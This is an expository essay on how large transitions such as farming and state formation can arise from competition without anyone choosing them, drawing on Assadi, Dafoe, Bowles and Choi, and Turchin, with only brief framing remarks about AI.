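# How AI transitions could emerge from competition without anyone deciding on them

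## What it means for a transition to happen without a decision

Competition between groups, firms and states can change the technology people use and the way they live, sometimes across the whole world. On one common account, farming displaced foraging this way, and some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to spread through society under similar pressure. An unchosen transition is a large change of this kind in which many people make local choices but no actor with power over the whole chooses the overall change.

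A transition can happen without anyone choosing it, even though it consists of many deliberate decisions to use a technology. A farmer sows a field, a general orders guns and a manager signs the contract for a new machine, usually for reasons they could state, but none of them picks the combined result. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, offers part of the explanation, which is that people have some foresight, some preferences about the long run and some ability to coordinate, but too little of each to choose where the world as a whole is heading. The present, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, hardly matches what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. However, poor foresight alone could explain much of that mismatch, even if a single ruler had made every decision. An account based on competition therefore has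 to show that people's dealings with their rivals pushed them towards the result.

### Assadi's definition and three claims about choice

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition among actors pushes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The resulting world must differ greatly and lastingly from the one that would have followed if the actors who were dominant before the competition began had been able to choose its course. The definition covers both good and bad results.

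The term excludes outcomes that count as choices. These include compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied, provided they lie within the range of bargains the dominant actors would have accepted, and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as an election. Assadi also excludes near-term extinction, even though failures to cooperate contribute to many extinction risks, and reserves the term for worlds where uncontrolled competition continues. He names three conditions that could in principle prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders.

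The definition is ambiguous about whose preferences matter. Its short form counts people ("almost no one"), while the longer explanation refers to the dominant actors. If a few powerful people would have welcomed a change that most others would have refused, the change meets one version of the definition but not the other. This matters whenever a technology benefits some people and harms others.

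Those who call a change unchosen may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one does little for the others.

They may mean that no one could have chosen the outcome. Assadi argues this about farming, claiming that global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology, so nobody could weigh farming against foraging on humanity's behalf. Testing such a claim requires evidence about institutions, especially whether any person or body could have forbidden the practice everywhere that mattered.

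Saying that a transition happened without a decision may instead mean that almost no one would have chosen it. Assadi treats this claim separately and more cautiously, writing that most people "probably" would not have chosen the destruction of the foraging way of life, given that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. This claim requires evidence about what people wanted, which for most people in the past has to be inferred from how they lived.

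The most ambitious claim is that the outcome would have happened no matter who had made the decisions. Andrew Critch calls a process with this property a robust agent-agnostic process. An online commenter, tkgilbert, describes it as one where roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than particular agents do. Allan Dafoe proposes a theory of similar scope, military-economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition limits which technologies and institutions can last.

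One of these claims can be true when another is false. A trade language can spread across a region where nobody has the power to impose it and almost everybody is glad to have it. A sports league can require protective equipment that its players would not wear on their own. If ten laboratories are all close to a discovery, one of them will probably make it no matter who runs them, and all ten may want it. The most common mistake is to infer "this would have happened anyway" from "no one could have chosen this". With no one in charge, an outcome may depend on accidents and a few local decisions, in which case it was far from inevitable.

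### Four mechanisms

Cultural group selection is the spread of a practice because groups that have it outgrow, absorb or defeat groups that lack it. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) illustrates it with the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, drawing on Kelly's research into bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Nuer bridewealth customs helped to maintain larger tribal systems, which could field more fighters. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. The customs could have this effect without any Nuer family thinking about war when it settled a marriage payment.

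This kind of selection works only if groups stay different from one another even as people move between them. Richerson and his co-authors attribute these lasting differences to people's tendency to copy the majority around them and to punish those who break local norms. They describe their own emphasis on group selection as controversial among evolutionary social scientists. A later review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, separates processes that act on whole groups, such as conquest and faster population growth, from decisions by individuals to copy a successful group or move to it. Many researchers use the same label for both, but the distinction matters considerably to the question of who decided, because a practice that spreads by copying does so through people who chose to copy it.

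Competitive adoption means taking up a practice because rivals that have it would otherwise win. The economist Thomas Schelling opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a 1969 Newsweek report on why ice-hockey players played without helmets even after a stick gravely injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage by making them less effective. Newsweek expected helmets to spread only through fear of injuries like Green's or through a compulsory rule. Yet players almost always favour such a rule when they vote in secret ballots, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

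EconPort, an economics teaching site, treats the case as a game between two teams that care more about winning than about safety. Each team would most like to play without helmets against opponents who wear them. Its second choice is for both teams to wear helmets, its third is for neither to, and its last is to be the only team wearing them. Going without is therefore the better choice whatever the other team does. But when both teams go without, their odds of winning are the same as if both wore helmets, and more players are injured. Competition was not the only reason players went without helmets. Bobby Hull, a star of the Chicago team, cited vanity, and other players feared ridicule.

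A race is a contest in which being first brings a prize and taking care slows a competitor down. Suppose that two newspapers receive the same tip and that checking it takes an hour. Being first is worth 10 to either paper. An unchecked story turns out to be wrong one time in five, and a retraction loses the paper 10. If both papers check, each comes first half the time and averages 5. If only one skips the check, it always comes first and averages 8 after losses from retractions, while its rival gets nothing. If both skip, each averages 3. Each paper does better by skipping, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had checked. Readers, who had no part in the decision, get more false stories.

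The example has the same structure as the helmets, but it also shows when the pressure to skip checking would disappear. If unchecked stories were wrong more than half the time, checking would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A race therefore reduces care only while each competitor gains more from speed than it loses from its own share of the harm.

Small local choices can also add up to a transition without such a contest. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. As Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts, the trains ran in all seasons and all weather but were slow and uncomfortable, so people who could travel by car, air or bus often did. Revenue fell short, and in May 1959 the railway shut the line, to the dismay of its commuters. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". The railway had to decide whether to keep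 the line based on revenue from travellers who were each deciding about one trip. No single car journey put the trains at risk, so no traveller had reason to consider the loss of the railway when choosing to drive.

Futility Closet describes the result as one that no one preferred. Kahn made the weaker claim that if a hundred consumers each choose an option and the market adds up their choices, it is "not necessarily true" that they would have voted for the total. He suggested imagining how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what people actually spent on fares, the closure was a market failure. Kahn thought they would have, but he based this on introspection, which is weak evidence of what a whole town wanted.

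Ithaca also fits Assadi's definition poorly. The airline and the bus company competed with the railway, but the travellers did not compete with one another, and those who took the train lost only time and comfort. So an outcome can arise without anyone choosing it even when competition plays only a modest part.

### How slow selection is on its own

These mechanisms work at very different speeds, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the share of groups that follow some practice. Suppose that in each generation the number of groups with the practice grows by a factor a, and the number without it by a factor b. The odds of the practice, p/(1 − p), are the ratio of groups with it to groups without it. Each generation multiplies these odds by w = a/b, so after t generations they have been multiplied by wᵗ.

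To go from 1% of groups to 99%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. Setting wᵗ = 9,801 and taking logarithms gives

t = ln 9,801 / ln w ≈ 9.19 / ln w.

With a multiplier of 1.02, the practice needs about 464 generations. At 25 years each, that is 11,600 years, longer than the roughly ten thousand years since farming began. With a multiplier of 1.10, it needs about 96 generations, or 2,400 years. The same formula applies to firms or products if a "generation" means one round of growth and failure among them, which may last a year or less.

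| Multiplier of the odds per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | Years, at 25 years a round | Years, at 1 year a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 464 | 11,600 | 464 |
| 1.10 | 96 | 2,400 | 96 |
| 1.5 | 23 | 570 | 23 |
| 2 | 13 | 330 | 13 |

For selection between societies to spread a practice this far within a century, or four generations, each generation would have to multiply the odds almost tenfold. A large military advantage may come near that locally, as the speed of the Nuer expansion suggests, but a modest advantage cannot. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used the rate at which defeated clans in New Guinea broke up to estimate that a practice good for its group could reach most groups in 500 to 1,000 years. That is faster than a multiplier of 1.10 would allow, but still far too slow to explain a change that happens within a lifetime.

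The formula also assumes that the advantage stays constant. Assadi doubts that it has in recent history, because technology has changed too quickly for the practices suited to any one level of it to displace their rivals.

Changes that take only decades therefore need a faster process. One is imitation, since a group can take up a practice without waiting for its neighbours to die out. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* uses a mathematical model to show that when people copy one another in a population divided into groups, norms that benefit the group spread rapidly under plausible conditions. Races are another, because the prize goes to whoever moves first and rivals have to respond at once. The third is selection among firms and products, where rounds are short and each round can multiply a product's odds by a large factor. For example, a product whose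 odds double every year goes from 1% of the market to 99% in about thirteen years. If competition is driving the spread of AI, it must be working through some mixture of these three processes.

### Four tests for a real case

Four questions help establish which mechanism was at work and how strong it was. The answers reveal little about what people would have preferred, so finding that out requires separate evidence, such as the players' secret ballots.

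A practice can spread because its adopters replace other groups, which suggests cultural group selection, or because they convert them, which suggests imitation or competitive adoption. Which of these happens depends largely on whether outsiders can see the practice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of groups of lobster fishers, contrasts radios, which neighbours can copy because they see the antennas on the boats, with an effective system of bookkeeping, which others may never copy. The bookkeeping could still spread if groups that never work it out tend to fail. A group can also be replaced while its members are converted. Many Dinka lineages survived their defeats and became part of Nuer tribes, so the fighting broke up groups without killing all their members.

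When competitive adoption or a race drives a transition, the people making the decisions often cite their rivals in letters, minutes or interviews, because both processes work through what they believe about their competitors. These statements need care, since "our rivals will do it anyway" is a convenient excuse for doing what one already wants to do. A private record from before the decision is stronger evidence than a public defence after it. A lack of such statements proves little if the cause was selection between groups, because that process can happen without anyone noticing it.

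Whether a change of decision-maker changed the outcome bears most directly on the claim that the result would have come about whoever had decided. The best evidence comes from a new ruler, owner or regulator who faces much the same pressures as the last one, or from neighbouring places under different authorities. If policy changes and the practice still arrives when expected, the pressure was strong. A delay of a generation is harder to classify, because an outcome can be robust in the long run even if when it happens and who is harmed depend heavily on who is in charge.

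If groups or firms turned a practice down and continued much as before, competition was not forcing anyone to adopt it, whatever the adopters believed. Assadi points out that many practices that look like competitive handicaps are widespread today, and gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But survival is weaker evidence when the process is slow. With a multiplier of 1.10 and generations of 25 years, a society that refuses could last for many centuries before the pressure removed it, whereas a firm in a market where the odds double every year would find out within a decade or so whether it could survive.

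## How farming replaced foraging

For most of their history, humans foraged for food by hunting wild animals and gathering wild plants. Farming, which now feeds nearly everyone, began about 11,500 years ago in southwest Asia and arose independently in several other regions, including China, Mexico and New Guinea.

Assadi explains the change by competition for land. Farming feeds more people than foraging on the same area of land, so farming communities grew larger than the bands of foragers around them. When growing populations brought the two into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years almost everybody was a farmer. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised this view in an essay that called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody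 chose farming for humanity.

He is tentative about this account. In a footnote to his paper, he calls it "at least a plausible interpretation" of results such as those of a 1991 genetic study of Europe by Robert Sokal and colleagues. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that no one left memoirs explaining why they became farmers. He also allows that farming may have been the better life, in which case the transition, though nobody decided on it, would have led to a life people would have chosen.

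The account fits the spread of farming much better than its invention. The first farmers in each region had no farming neighbours, so pressure from farmers cannot explain why they started farming.

### Why foragers began to farm

The simplest explanation is that farming was an easier way to get food. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, tested this by comparing the food energy people get from an hour of farming with what they get from an hour of foraging. He used data on five foraging populations and on 15 crops that recent farmers grew with hand tools, mostly where land was plentiful. He counted the hours spent on grinding and husking as well as field work, and included the work of growing grain that rots in storage or is replanted as seed.

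Foraging yielded about 1,662 kilocalories an hour on average and cultivation about 1,041, or 63% as much. Bowles then adjusted for two disadvantages of farming. A farmer who depends on two crops suffers more from bad weather than a forager who uses nine wild species, and he estimated that this risk lowers the effective value of the food by 8% for the farmer and 2% for the forager. Farmers also work months before they can eat what they grow. After both adjustments, cultivation yielded 58% or 59% as much as foraging, depending on how heavily the delay counts.

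With only five foraging populations, the result is statistically fragile. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would turn up less than 0.5% of the time according to a test based on ranks, but almost 8% of the time according to a comparison of averages. Recent farmers and foragers also may not closely resemble those of 11,000 years ago, but most of the known biases make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over millennia, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. The main bias in the other direction is that early farmers had more land to choose from, so Bowles raised all the farming figures by about 8%.

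A forager could still have had good reason to plant something. In deciding how to spend one more hour, a forager would compare planting with the least rewarding kind of foraging, not with the average. If the best wild foods bring in 3,000 kilocalories an hour and the worst bring in 700, a person gains by replacing the worst with a garden that yields 1,000, but would lose by going on to replace the best. Individual choice can therefore explain why many foragers gardened a little, but it doesn't easily explain why some of their descendants came to live almost entirely on crops.

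Population pressure might have closed the gap. *Spread of the cycles* sets out the argument that each additional hour of foraging brings in less food as more people hunt and gather on the same land, while farmers with spare land to clear get a steady return. Above some population density, farming therefore yields more food per hour. This requires foragers to have been crowded, but Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite burial studies of ages at death which suggest that the population of the Levant was steady or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there. Declines before the first farming in Europe and North America lasted even longer.

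Other explanations start from climate. Temperatures rose and varied less from year to year after about 11,700 years ago, which made it easier to grow plants and stay in one place. The economist Andrea Matranga emphasises that rainfall and temperature also became more seasonal at around the same time. Where food is abundant in one season and scarce in another, people benefit from storing it, and those with full stores have reason to settle beside them. On this account, foragers settled down to even out their food supply, and settled life then led to farming. They may have accepted a poorer average diet in return for fewer hungry months, which would help explain why they took up farming even though it produced little food per hour of work.

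### Property as a condition for farming

Climate alone doesn't explain why so few groups started farming. By the time conditions had improved, there were tens of thousands of largely independent human groups, and Bowles and Choi count at most about a dozen that took up farming on their own. The others are unlikely to have lacked the knowledge, since foragers depended on knowing how plants grow. The two economists argue that the obstacle was the custom of sharing food. They cite the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, among whom two men once planted some rice. Other members of the group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, as their customs required for any large amount of food, and the two men gave up farming.

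Their model shows how such a custom could block farming and how a group might escape it. People meet in pairs, each with some food, and follow one of two strategies. Sharers divide food equally, except with people who have refused to share in the past, whom they fight. Owners keep what they have obtained, defend it, and usually leave other people's food alone. Let v be the value of the food, c the cost of losing a fight, which is greater than v, and μ the probability that an owner disputes someone else's possession. Owning then pays better than sharing only if the proportion of owners in the group exceeds

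b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c.

A lone owner among sharers does badly because everyone fights him, but an owner among other owners seldom has to fight. So owners switch back to sharing below the threshold, and sharers switch to owning above it. With v = 10 and c = 20, the threshold is 95% when owners dispute possession four times in five, and 80% when they do so one time in five. Private property is therefore easier to establish when possession is clear. Possession is clearer in a settled group than in a mobile one, because it is fairly obvious who owns a house or a store of nuts.

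The next step is to let people choose between foraging and farming. A farmer has to invest seed and labour in advance, and loses that investment if someone else takes the crop. In a group of sharers, farming is therefore worthwhile only if it outproduces foraging by more than the investment, which Bowles's estimates make unlikely. In a group of owners, farmers also get into fewer disputes than foragers, because a field or a granary is easier to mark out and defend than wild animals spread over many square kilometres. If avoiding conflict saves them enough, farmers can be better off than foragers even when farming produces less food per hour.

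In the model, a group of sharers crosses the threshold when enough of its members happen to act against their immediate interest at the same time. People occasionally do this, but rarely all at once. As an invented example, suppose a group has twelve households, the threshold is 80%, and each household has a one in ten chance of starting to defend its property in a given period, independently of the others. At least ten households would have to start in the same period, which would happen about once in 180 million periods. Among 20,000 such groups, it would happen somewhere about once in 9,000 periods. Bowles and Choi regard this rarity as a strength of the model, because farming did arise very rarely.

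The model allows for several histories, and the two economists match them to archaeological sites. At Abu Hureyra in Syria and Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, settled foragers probably had private houses, stores or fishing gear before they grew crops. Some Californian groups had private property in boats and stores but never took up farming. At Ohalo II, a site in the Levant, people cultivated wild cereals for a time 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. Finds from the next eight thousand years in the area include nothing comparable.

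Property customs from before writing left few traces, so these matches show only that the account could have happened. The economists have also changed their minds about the order of events. Bowles and Choi (2013), in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, presented farming and private property as developing together, while the 2019 paper gives property the leading role. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, built on the 2013 model and also found that farming could start without being more productive. A rival proposal, *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis*, likewise gives farming no productivity advantage, but suggests that it eased the conflicts over resources that arise when foragers live in larger groups.

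Bowles and Choi concede that their random process works only for very small groups. In a settlement of a hundred families, the required coincidence would practically never occur, yet villages of about that size may have been among the first to farm in southwest Asia. They suggest that people in these villages might have acted jointly, through "deliberation among peers". If so, some of the first farmers may have adopted new property rules by talking them over, although none of them could have foreseen what farming would do to the rest of the world.

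### Moving farmers and converted foragers

Once a few groups depended on farming, it could spread in two ways. Farmers could move into new territory with their crops (demic diffusion), or foragers could learn to farm from their neighbours (cultural diffusion). The genes of the people in a region should change when farming arrives if farmers moved in, but stay much the same if local foragers learned to farm.

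Sokal and his colleagues looked for this pattern in living people. They compared genetic differences among Europeans with the dates at which farming reached different parts of the continent. After adjusting for the tendency of people who live far apart to differ anyway, they concluded that farmers had moved. But living Europeans also descend from people who arrived after the first farmers, including migrants from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and later arrivals can blur or imitate an older pattern.

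DNA from ancient skeletons largely avoids that problem. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* follows a genetic marker, inherited from mothers, that was common among early farmers in Syria and almost absent among foragers. The marker's decline across Europe fits the idea that farming spread mainly because farmers moved, although the data were sparse and the result holds only at an 80% confidence level. According to *Female and Male Perspectives on the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, both male and female farmers migrated and had children with local foragers.

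*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) estimates how often foragers learned farming from farmers. In its simulation of Europe, individuals move, have children, compete for local resources and die at ages estimated from Neolithic skeletons, and foragers near farmers sometimes take up farming. The researchers set the distance people typically moved so that farming advanced by about 1 km a year, the speed that radiocarbon dates suggest. They then varied the rate of learning and compared the resulting ancestry with that of 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago, leaving out anyone with more than 5% steppe ancestry.

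The best match came from a learning rate of about 0.001 a year. At the edge of the expansion, that means one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year, or about one in forty over a 25-year generation. Learning on this scale made farming advance only 0.5% faster than the movement of farmers alone would have. The surviving forager ancestry could instead have come from mixed families, but then more than 98% of matings would have had to be within each group.

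Ancestry is a sensitive measure because the effect of conversion compounds. Converts at the edge of the expansion raise farming families, and their descendants are among the first to settle the next stretch of land. In the simulation, a learning rate above 0.003 a year reduced farmer ancestry to less than half across most of the landscape. The speed of the advance barely changes over this range. Earlier researchers relied on speed, which helps explain why their estimates of how much learning contributed to it ranged from nothing to about 40%.

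The estimated learning rate also stayed fairly stable, at roughly 0.0007 to 0.0013 a year, when LaPolice and colleagues used different maps, death rates, migration routes and periods. But this low rate is weak evidence about what people wanted, because it could mean that foragers disliked farming, that farmers kept them out, or that foragers died or left before they could learn. The simulation contains no warfare, and its foragers disappear because a much denser population outcompetes them for resources. It therefore supports Assadi's claim that farmers replaced foragers, but doesn't show that they did so by fighting.

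Outside Europe, in Anatolia (modern Turkey), local foragers took up farming themselves, and their descendants carried it into Europe. LaPolice and colleagues show that continuity of ancestry, as in parts of the Near East, does not prove that farming spread by learning, though researchers have sometimes treated it as proof. At learning rates between 0.005 and 0.1 a year, farming still advances mainly because farmers move, yet most of the ancestry in distant regions remains local. A region's genes can therefore look much the same before and after farming arrives, even where farmers' population growth drove the change.

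### The health of early farmers

The claim that almost no one would have chosen farming rests largely on evidence from skeletons. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles wrote that the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers in many regions. Archaeologists have often reported this pattern, and they dispute its cause more than its existence. One possible cause is poor nutrition, since the first farmers ate a narrower range of foods and probably got less protein. Bowles points to infections, which spread more easily because farmers lived close to one another and to their animals. The farmers' small size and poor health are therefore weak evidence that farming produced too little food.

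Skeletons can also mislead about how healthy people were. Many diseases mark the bones only of people who survive them for a while, so a population with more marked bones may include more survivors. A growing population also has many children, so more of the dead in its cemeteries are young, even if nobody's chances of survival have got worse. These problems make the size of the decline in health uncertain, but they do not mean there was no decline.

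A practice that makes people less healthy can still spread if it increases their numbers. Settled mothers can have their next child sooner than mobile foragers, who have to carry small children, and farming populations grew after the transition even where people became shorter. Bowles suggests that farming also spread by force. Farmers had more reason to arm themselves because grain and livestock are worth stealing, and they had the numbers to take land from their neighbours.

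It is harder to establish whether people would have refused this bargain, because skeletons and calorie counts don't show what they preferred. The botanist Jack Harlan harvested wild wheat in Turkey with a flint sickle to see what early gatherers could have obtained, and later concluded that farming was not attractive enough for gatherers to adopt it on first contact. That supports Assadi's view that they would "probably" have refused. But some people may have valued larger families or a permanent home enough to accept the harder work.

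### The argument that people chose

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that farming did not trap people once they had started. They argue that for thousands of years people grew crops as one activity among several, took up farming and dropped it, and deliberately avoided depending on it.

The archaeology of the Near East gives this argument considerable support. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes people who gathered plants flexibly, with a small part of that gathering being wild cereals cut with sickles, long before anyone depended on crops. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* reports that many scholars now think farming arose slowly in the region and in different ways in different places, and that people may have cultivated wild cereals well before the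 plants were domesticated.

The slow pace of domestication is the strongest evidence of part-time farming. According to work that Bowles cites, people could fully domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten human generations, or about 250 years. Rice in China may have taken as long as five thousand years. People who relied on their fields and resowed their seed would probably have changed the plants much sooner, so the delay suggests that early growers did not depend on their crops. The way they harvested could also explain the delay. Cutting the stalks favours plants that hold on to their ripe seeds, as domesticated cereals do, but beating the seeds into a basket does not, so even committed growers who harvested by beating could have left a wild plant largely unchanged.

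Some communities gave up crops. Graeber and Wengrow's best-known example is Neolithic Britain, where people abandoned cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, while keeping their cattle and pigs. *Spread of the cycles* also mentions historical returns from farming to foraging. These cases suggest that communities could stop farming after they had started. It is less clear that the British example shows an escape from competition, because the people there still kept herds and lived among others who did the same.

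Mixed ways of life were also durable. In data on 870 small-scale societies, most of which ethnographers described in the mid-twentieth century, 21% of the societies got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming or herding. That is a large share if mixed economies were only a brief stage on the way to farming. *Let's go fishing*, a study of such economies, traces that assumption to an older theory in which foraging and farming were incompatible. Bowles and Choi use the same data to argue that people tend towards one extreme or the other, since about 23% of the societies got at most 15% of their food from farming or herding and another 23% got at least 85% from it.

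Farming also did not settle how people would live together. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* uses differences in house size to measure inequality over the two thousand years after farming began in several regions. It finds that greater productivity did not lead directly to greater inequality, and stresses that the later outcome was open. Competition may therefore explain why people farmed without explaining who owned the harvest or who gave orders.

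Political scientist James C. Scott emphasizes coercion. In *Against the Grain* (2017), he argues that people lived in settled communities and grew crops for thousands of years before the first states, and that early states depended on grain because tax collectors could see it in the fields, measure it and carry it away. In his account, rulers helped make people depend on cereals, while many people outside their reach continued to combine farming with hunting, herding and gathering. Bowles and Choi cite an earlier book of his that describes states trying to make mobile people and growers of root crops settle down and raise cereals.

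Scott's argument concerns the later history of farming rather than its start. Farming in southwest Asia began about six thousand years before the first state, and the gap was also long in every other region where farming arose independently. So rulers cannot have imposed the first farming. But where a state later forced people to grow grain, someone decided on the change, and competition between populations is at most part of the explanation.

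Graeber, Wengrow and Scott show that many people had real alternatives for a very long time, but this doesn't mean that anyone chose the worldwide result. A village that planted barley for a few seasons and then stopped was deciding about its own food, much as the Ithaca travellers were deciding about their own journeys. It could stop only if it had somewhere to forage, and each valley that farmers filled left less wild land for people who wanted to go back.

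### How farming fares on the four tests

In most of Europe, farmers replaced foragers, and the evidence for selection between groups there is about as good as prehistory allows. Farming spread at 1 km a year and took about three thousand years to cross the continent, long enough for even a modest advantage in each generation to matter. In Anatolia, where foragers took up farming themselves, imitation or local decisions may have played a larger part.

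We cannot apply the test of whether people cited their rivals as a reason to change. Nobody can know whether a forager in central Europe started to plant because farmers were taking the hunting grounds, because a relative had married a farmer, or because the hunting had been bad that year. Competitive adoption therefore has no direct support here, though this does not count against selection between groups.

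There were no rulers to replace, so the closest comparison to a change of decision-makers is between the regions where farming began independently. People in these regions had different languages, customs and crops, yet they began to farm within a few thousand years of one another, after a very long period with no lasting farming anywhere. Farming would therefore probably have begun somewhere in the warmer, steadier climate, whoever had lived there. We can't conclude this about any particular group, since the great majority never began farming on their own.

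Many groups survived without farming, even on land that suited it. Foragers held good farmland in parts of California and the Western Cape of South Africa until Europeans arrived in the past five centuries. Australians remained foragers until the late eighteenth century, although large areas of the continent suit crops that people were growing in nearby New Guinea. Aboriginal Australians borrowed tools and techniques from farmers in the region but did not take up farming. Bowles and Choi attribute this to a lack of private property, while someone who thinks people chose whether to farm could call it a refusal. Either way, knowing about farming put little pressure on them to adopt it. The pressure became hard to resist when a growing population of farmers arrived and wanted the land.

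## War between societies and the growth of states

Farming made dense populations possible, but nobody lived in a state until thousands of years after it began. A state has a central government that rules a territory and usually taxes the people in it, and almost everyone lives in one today. Over the past ten thousand years, the scale on which people cooperate has grown from societies of hundreds or a few thousand to societies of hundreds of millions or more, according to *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022).

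Functionalist theories explain the growth of states by the problems that states solved, such as building irrigation works, protecting long-distance trade and storing food for bad years. Conflict theories emphasise either struggles between classes or wars between societies. If war was the main cause, states could have spread without anyone choosing a world of states, because societies without them would have lost their land or had to form states too.

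### Dafoe's theory of competition

Dafoe proposed military-economic adaptationism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars use the term to dismiss a claim, and many prefer constructivism, the view that people's interests and ideas determine what a technology becomes. Dafoe argues that each view can be right under certain conditions, and he proposes competition as the reason determinism is sometimes right.

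The argument starts from the fact that societies try different combinations of technology and institutions for many reasons, including religion, habit and accident. Some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies. Where competition is intense, societies with weaker combinations lose territory, fall under a rival's rule or copy the rival. After a long time, the combinations that remain are therefore mostly those that let societies compete successfully in war and trade, whether or not anyone understands why they work or likes them.

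On this account, competition limits the paths open to societies but may leave more than one. If several forms of government are about equally good at raising an army, custom or a ruler's taste can decide between them. A society protected by mountains or an ocean may also keep arrangements that would fail elsewhere. Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of what he calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which some process, not necessarily war or trade, filters technologies and institutions. If that process is selection by the preferences of engineers, customers or officials, the theory is constructivist.

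The most important condition is the scale of analysis. In 307 BC, King Wuling of Zhao, a state in northern China, ordered his soldiers to fight as mounted archers and dress like the nomads beyond his border. Sima Qian, a historian who wrote about two centuries later, describes how the king's uncle and other nobles objected to giving up ancestral customs, and how the king persuaded them. A historian of the court of Zhao could see this as a decision that might have gone the other way, and still agree that cavalry was spreading from the steppe through one farming society after another across Eurasia during the first millennium BC. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a more conservative king might have delayed cavalry in Zhao, and the state might have lost its independence as a result, but he could hardly have stopped cavalry from spreading.

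The theory can easily become circular. If survival is the only sign that an institution was competitive, no evidence could count against the claim that competition selects competitive institutions. Testing the theory requires a measure of competition that doesn't depend on knowing who won, and a prediction about where or when particular institutions should appear.

### What selection between groups requires

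Cultural group selection needs lasting differences between groups, and those differences must affect whether groups survive, expand or break up.

Differences between groups are hard to maintain because people move. Suppose everyone in one group follows a practice and nobody in the neighbouring group does. In each generation, 5% of each group moves to the other and keeps its old habits. The gap between the groups then shrinks by a tenth every generation, from 100 percentage points to 35 after ten generations and 12 after twenty. Now suppose that in every generation half the people who differ from their group's majority adopt the majority's practice. The gap then settles at about 91 points. Selection between groups has little to act on in the first case but can work in the second, because local pressure to conform works faster than migration. Genetic differences between groups rarely persist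 in this way, since newcomers can learn local customs but cannot change their ancestry.

Critics object that groups also copy one another deliberately, which conformity doesn't prevent. When a whole society decides to copy a successful neighbour, the difference between them disappears. Horses and iron weapons did spread this way, and to that extent their spread was competitive adoption rather than selection between groups. But borrowing gives the threatened society an alternative to losing, and the two sides still compete on whatever is harder to copy, such as honest tax collection or soldiers' loyalty to people they have never met.

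Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated how often groups in New Guinea ceased to exist, using ethnographers' accounts of wars between small communities before colonial governments suppressed the fighting. The rates ranged from about 2% of groups per generation among some peoples to about 31% among others. In most cases, a group ended when its survivors scattered to live with relatives and allies.

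These rates limit how fast selection can work. If a practice protected groups completely, only groups without it would break up. Assume also that the surviving groups of both kinds divide at the same rate to fill the empty land. If a proportion e of the groups without the practice break up in each generation, the ratio of groups with it to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. At the highest New Guinea rate, the practice would take about 25 generations, or 620 years, to spread from 1% of groups to 99%. At the lowest rate, it would take about 455 generations, or more than 11,000 years. No real practice protects a group completely, since numbers, allies and luck also decide wars, so the researchers' own estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is closer to a minimum than to a typical figure. But states took several thousand years to grow, which is long enough for selection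 at the higher rates to matter.

### A simulation of the Old World

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested whether war could have produced the historical pattern of large states. They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 on a map divided into squares 100 km across. Each square of farmland starts as a small independent community. Communities can acquire institutions that help hold large groups together, but these take resources to maintain and tend to decay. Societies with more of these institutions win more wars and are less likely to split. When a society conquers a square, the people there may adopt the winner's institutions.

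In the simulation, horse-based military technology begins in the farming squares next to the Eurasian steppe and spreads outwards. It makes war more intense, so a defeated community is more likely to lose its old institutions. Mountains make communities easier to defend. No ruler plans anything, and institutions arise by random change.

The researchers compared the results with where large states existed in each of three periods. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation, but only 16% when they removed the spread of military technology. This comparison is more informative than the 65% alone, because a model with adjustable settings can often fit the data reasonably well. It shows that large states clustered where the theory predicts war was most intense, and it provides the required measure that doesn't depend on who won.

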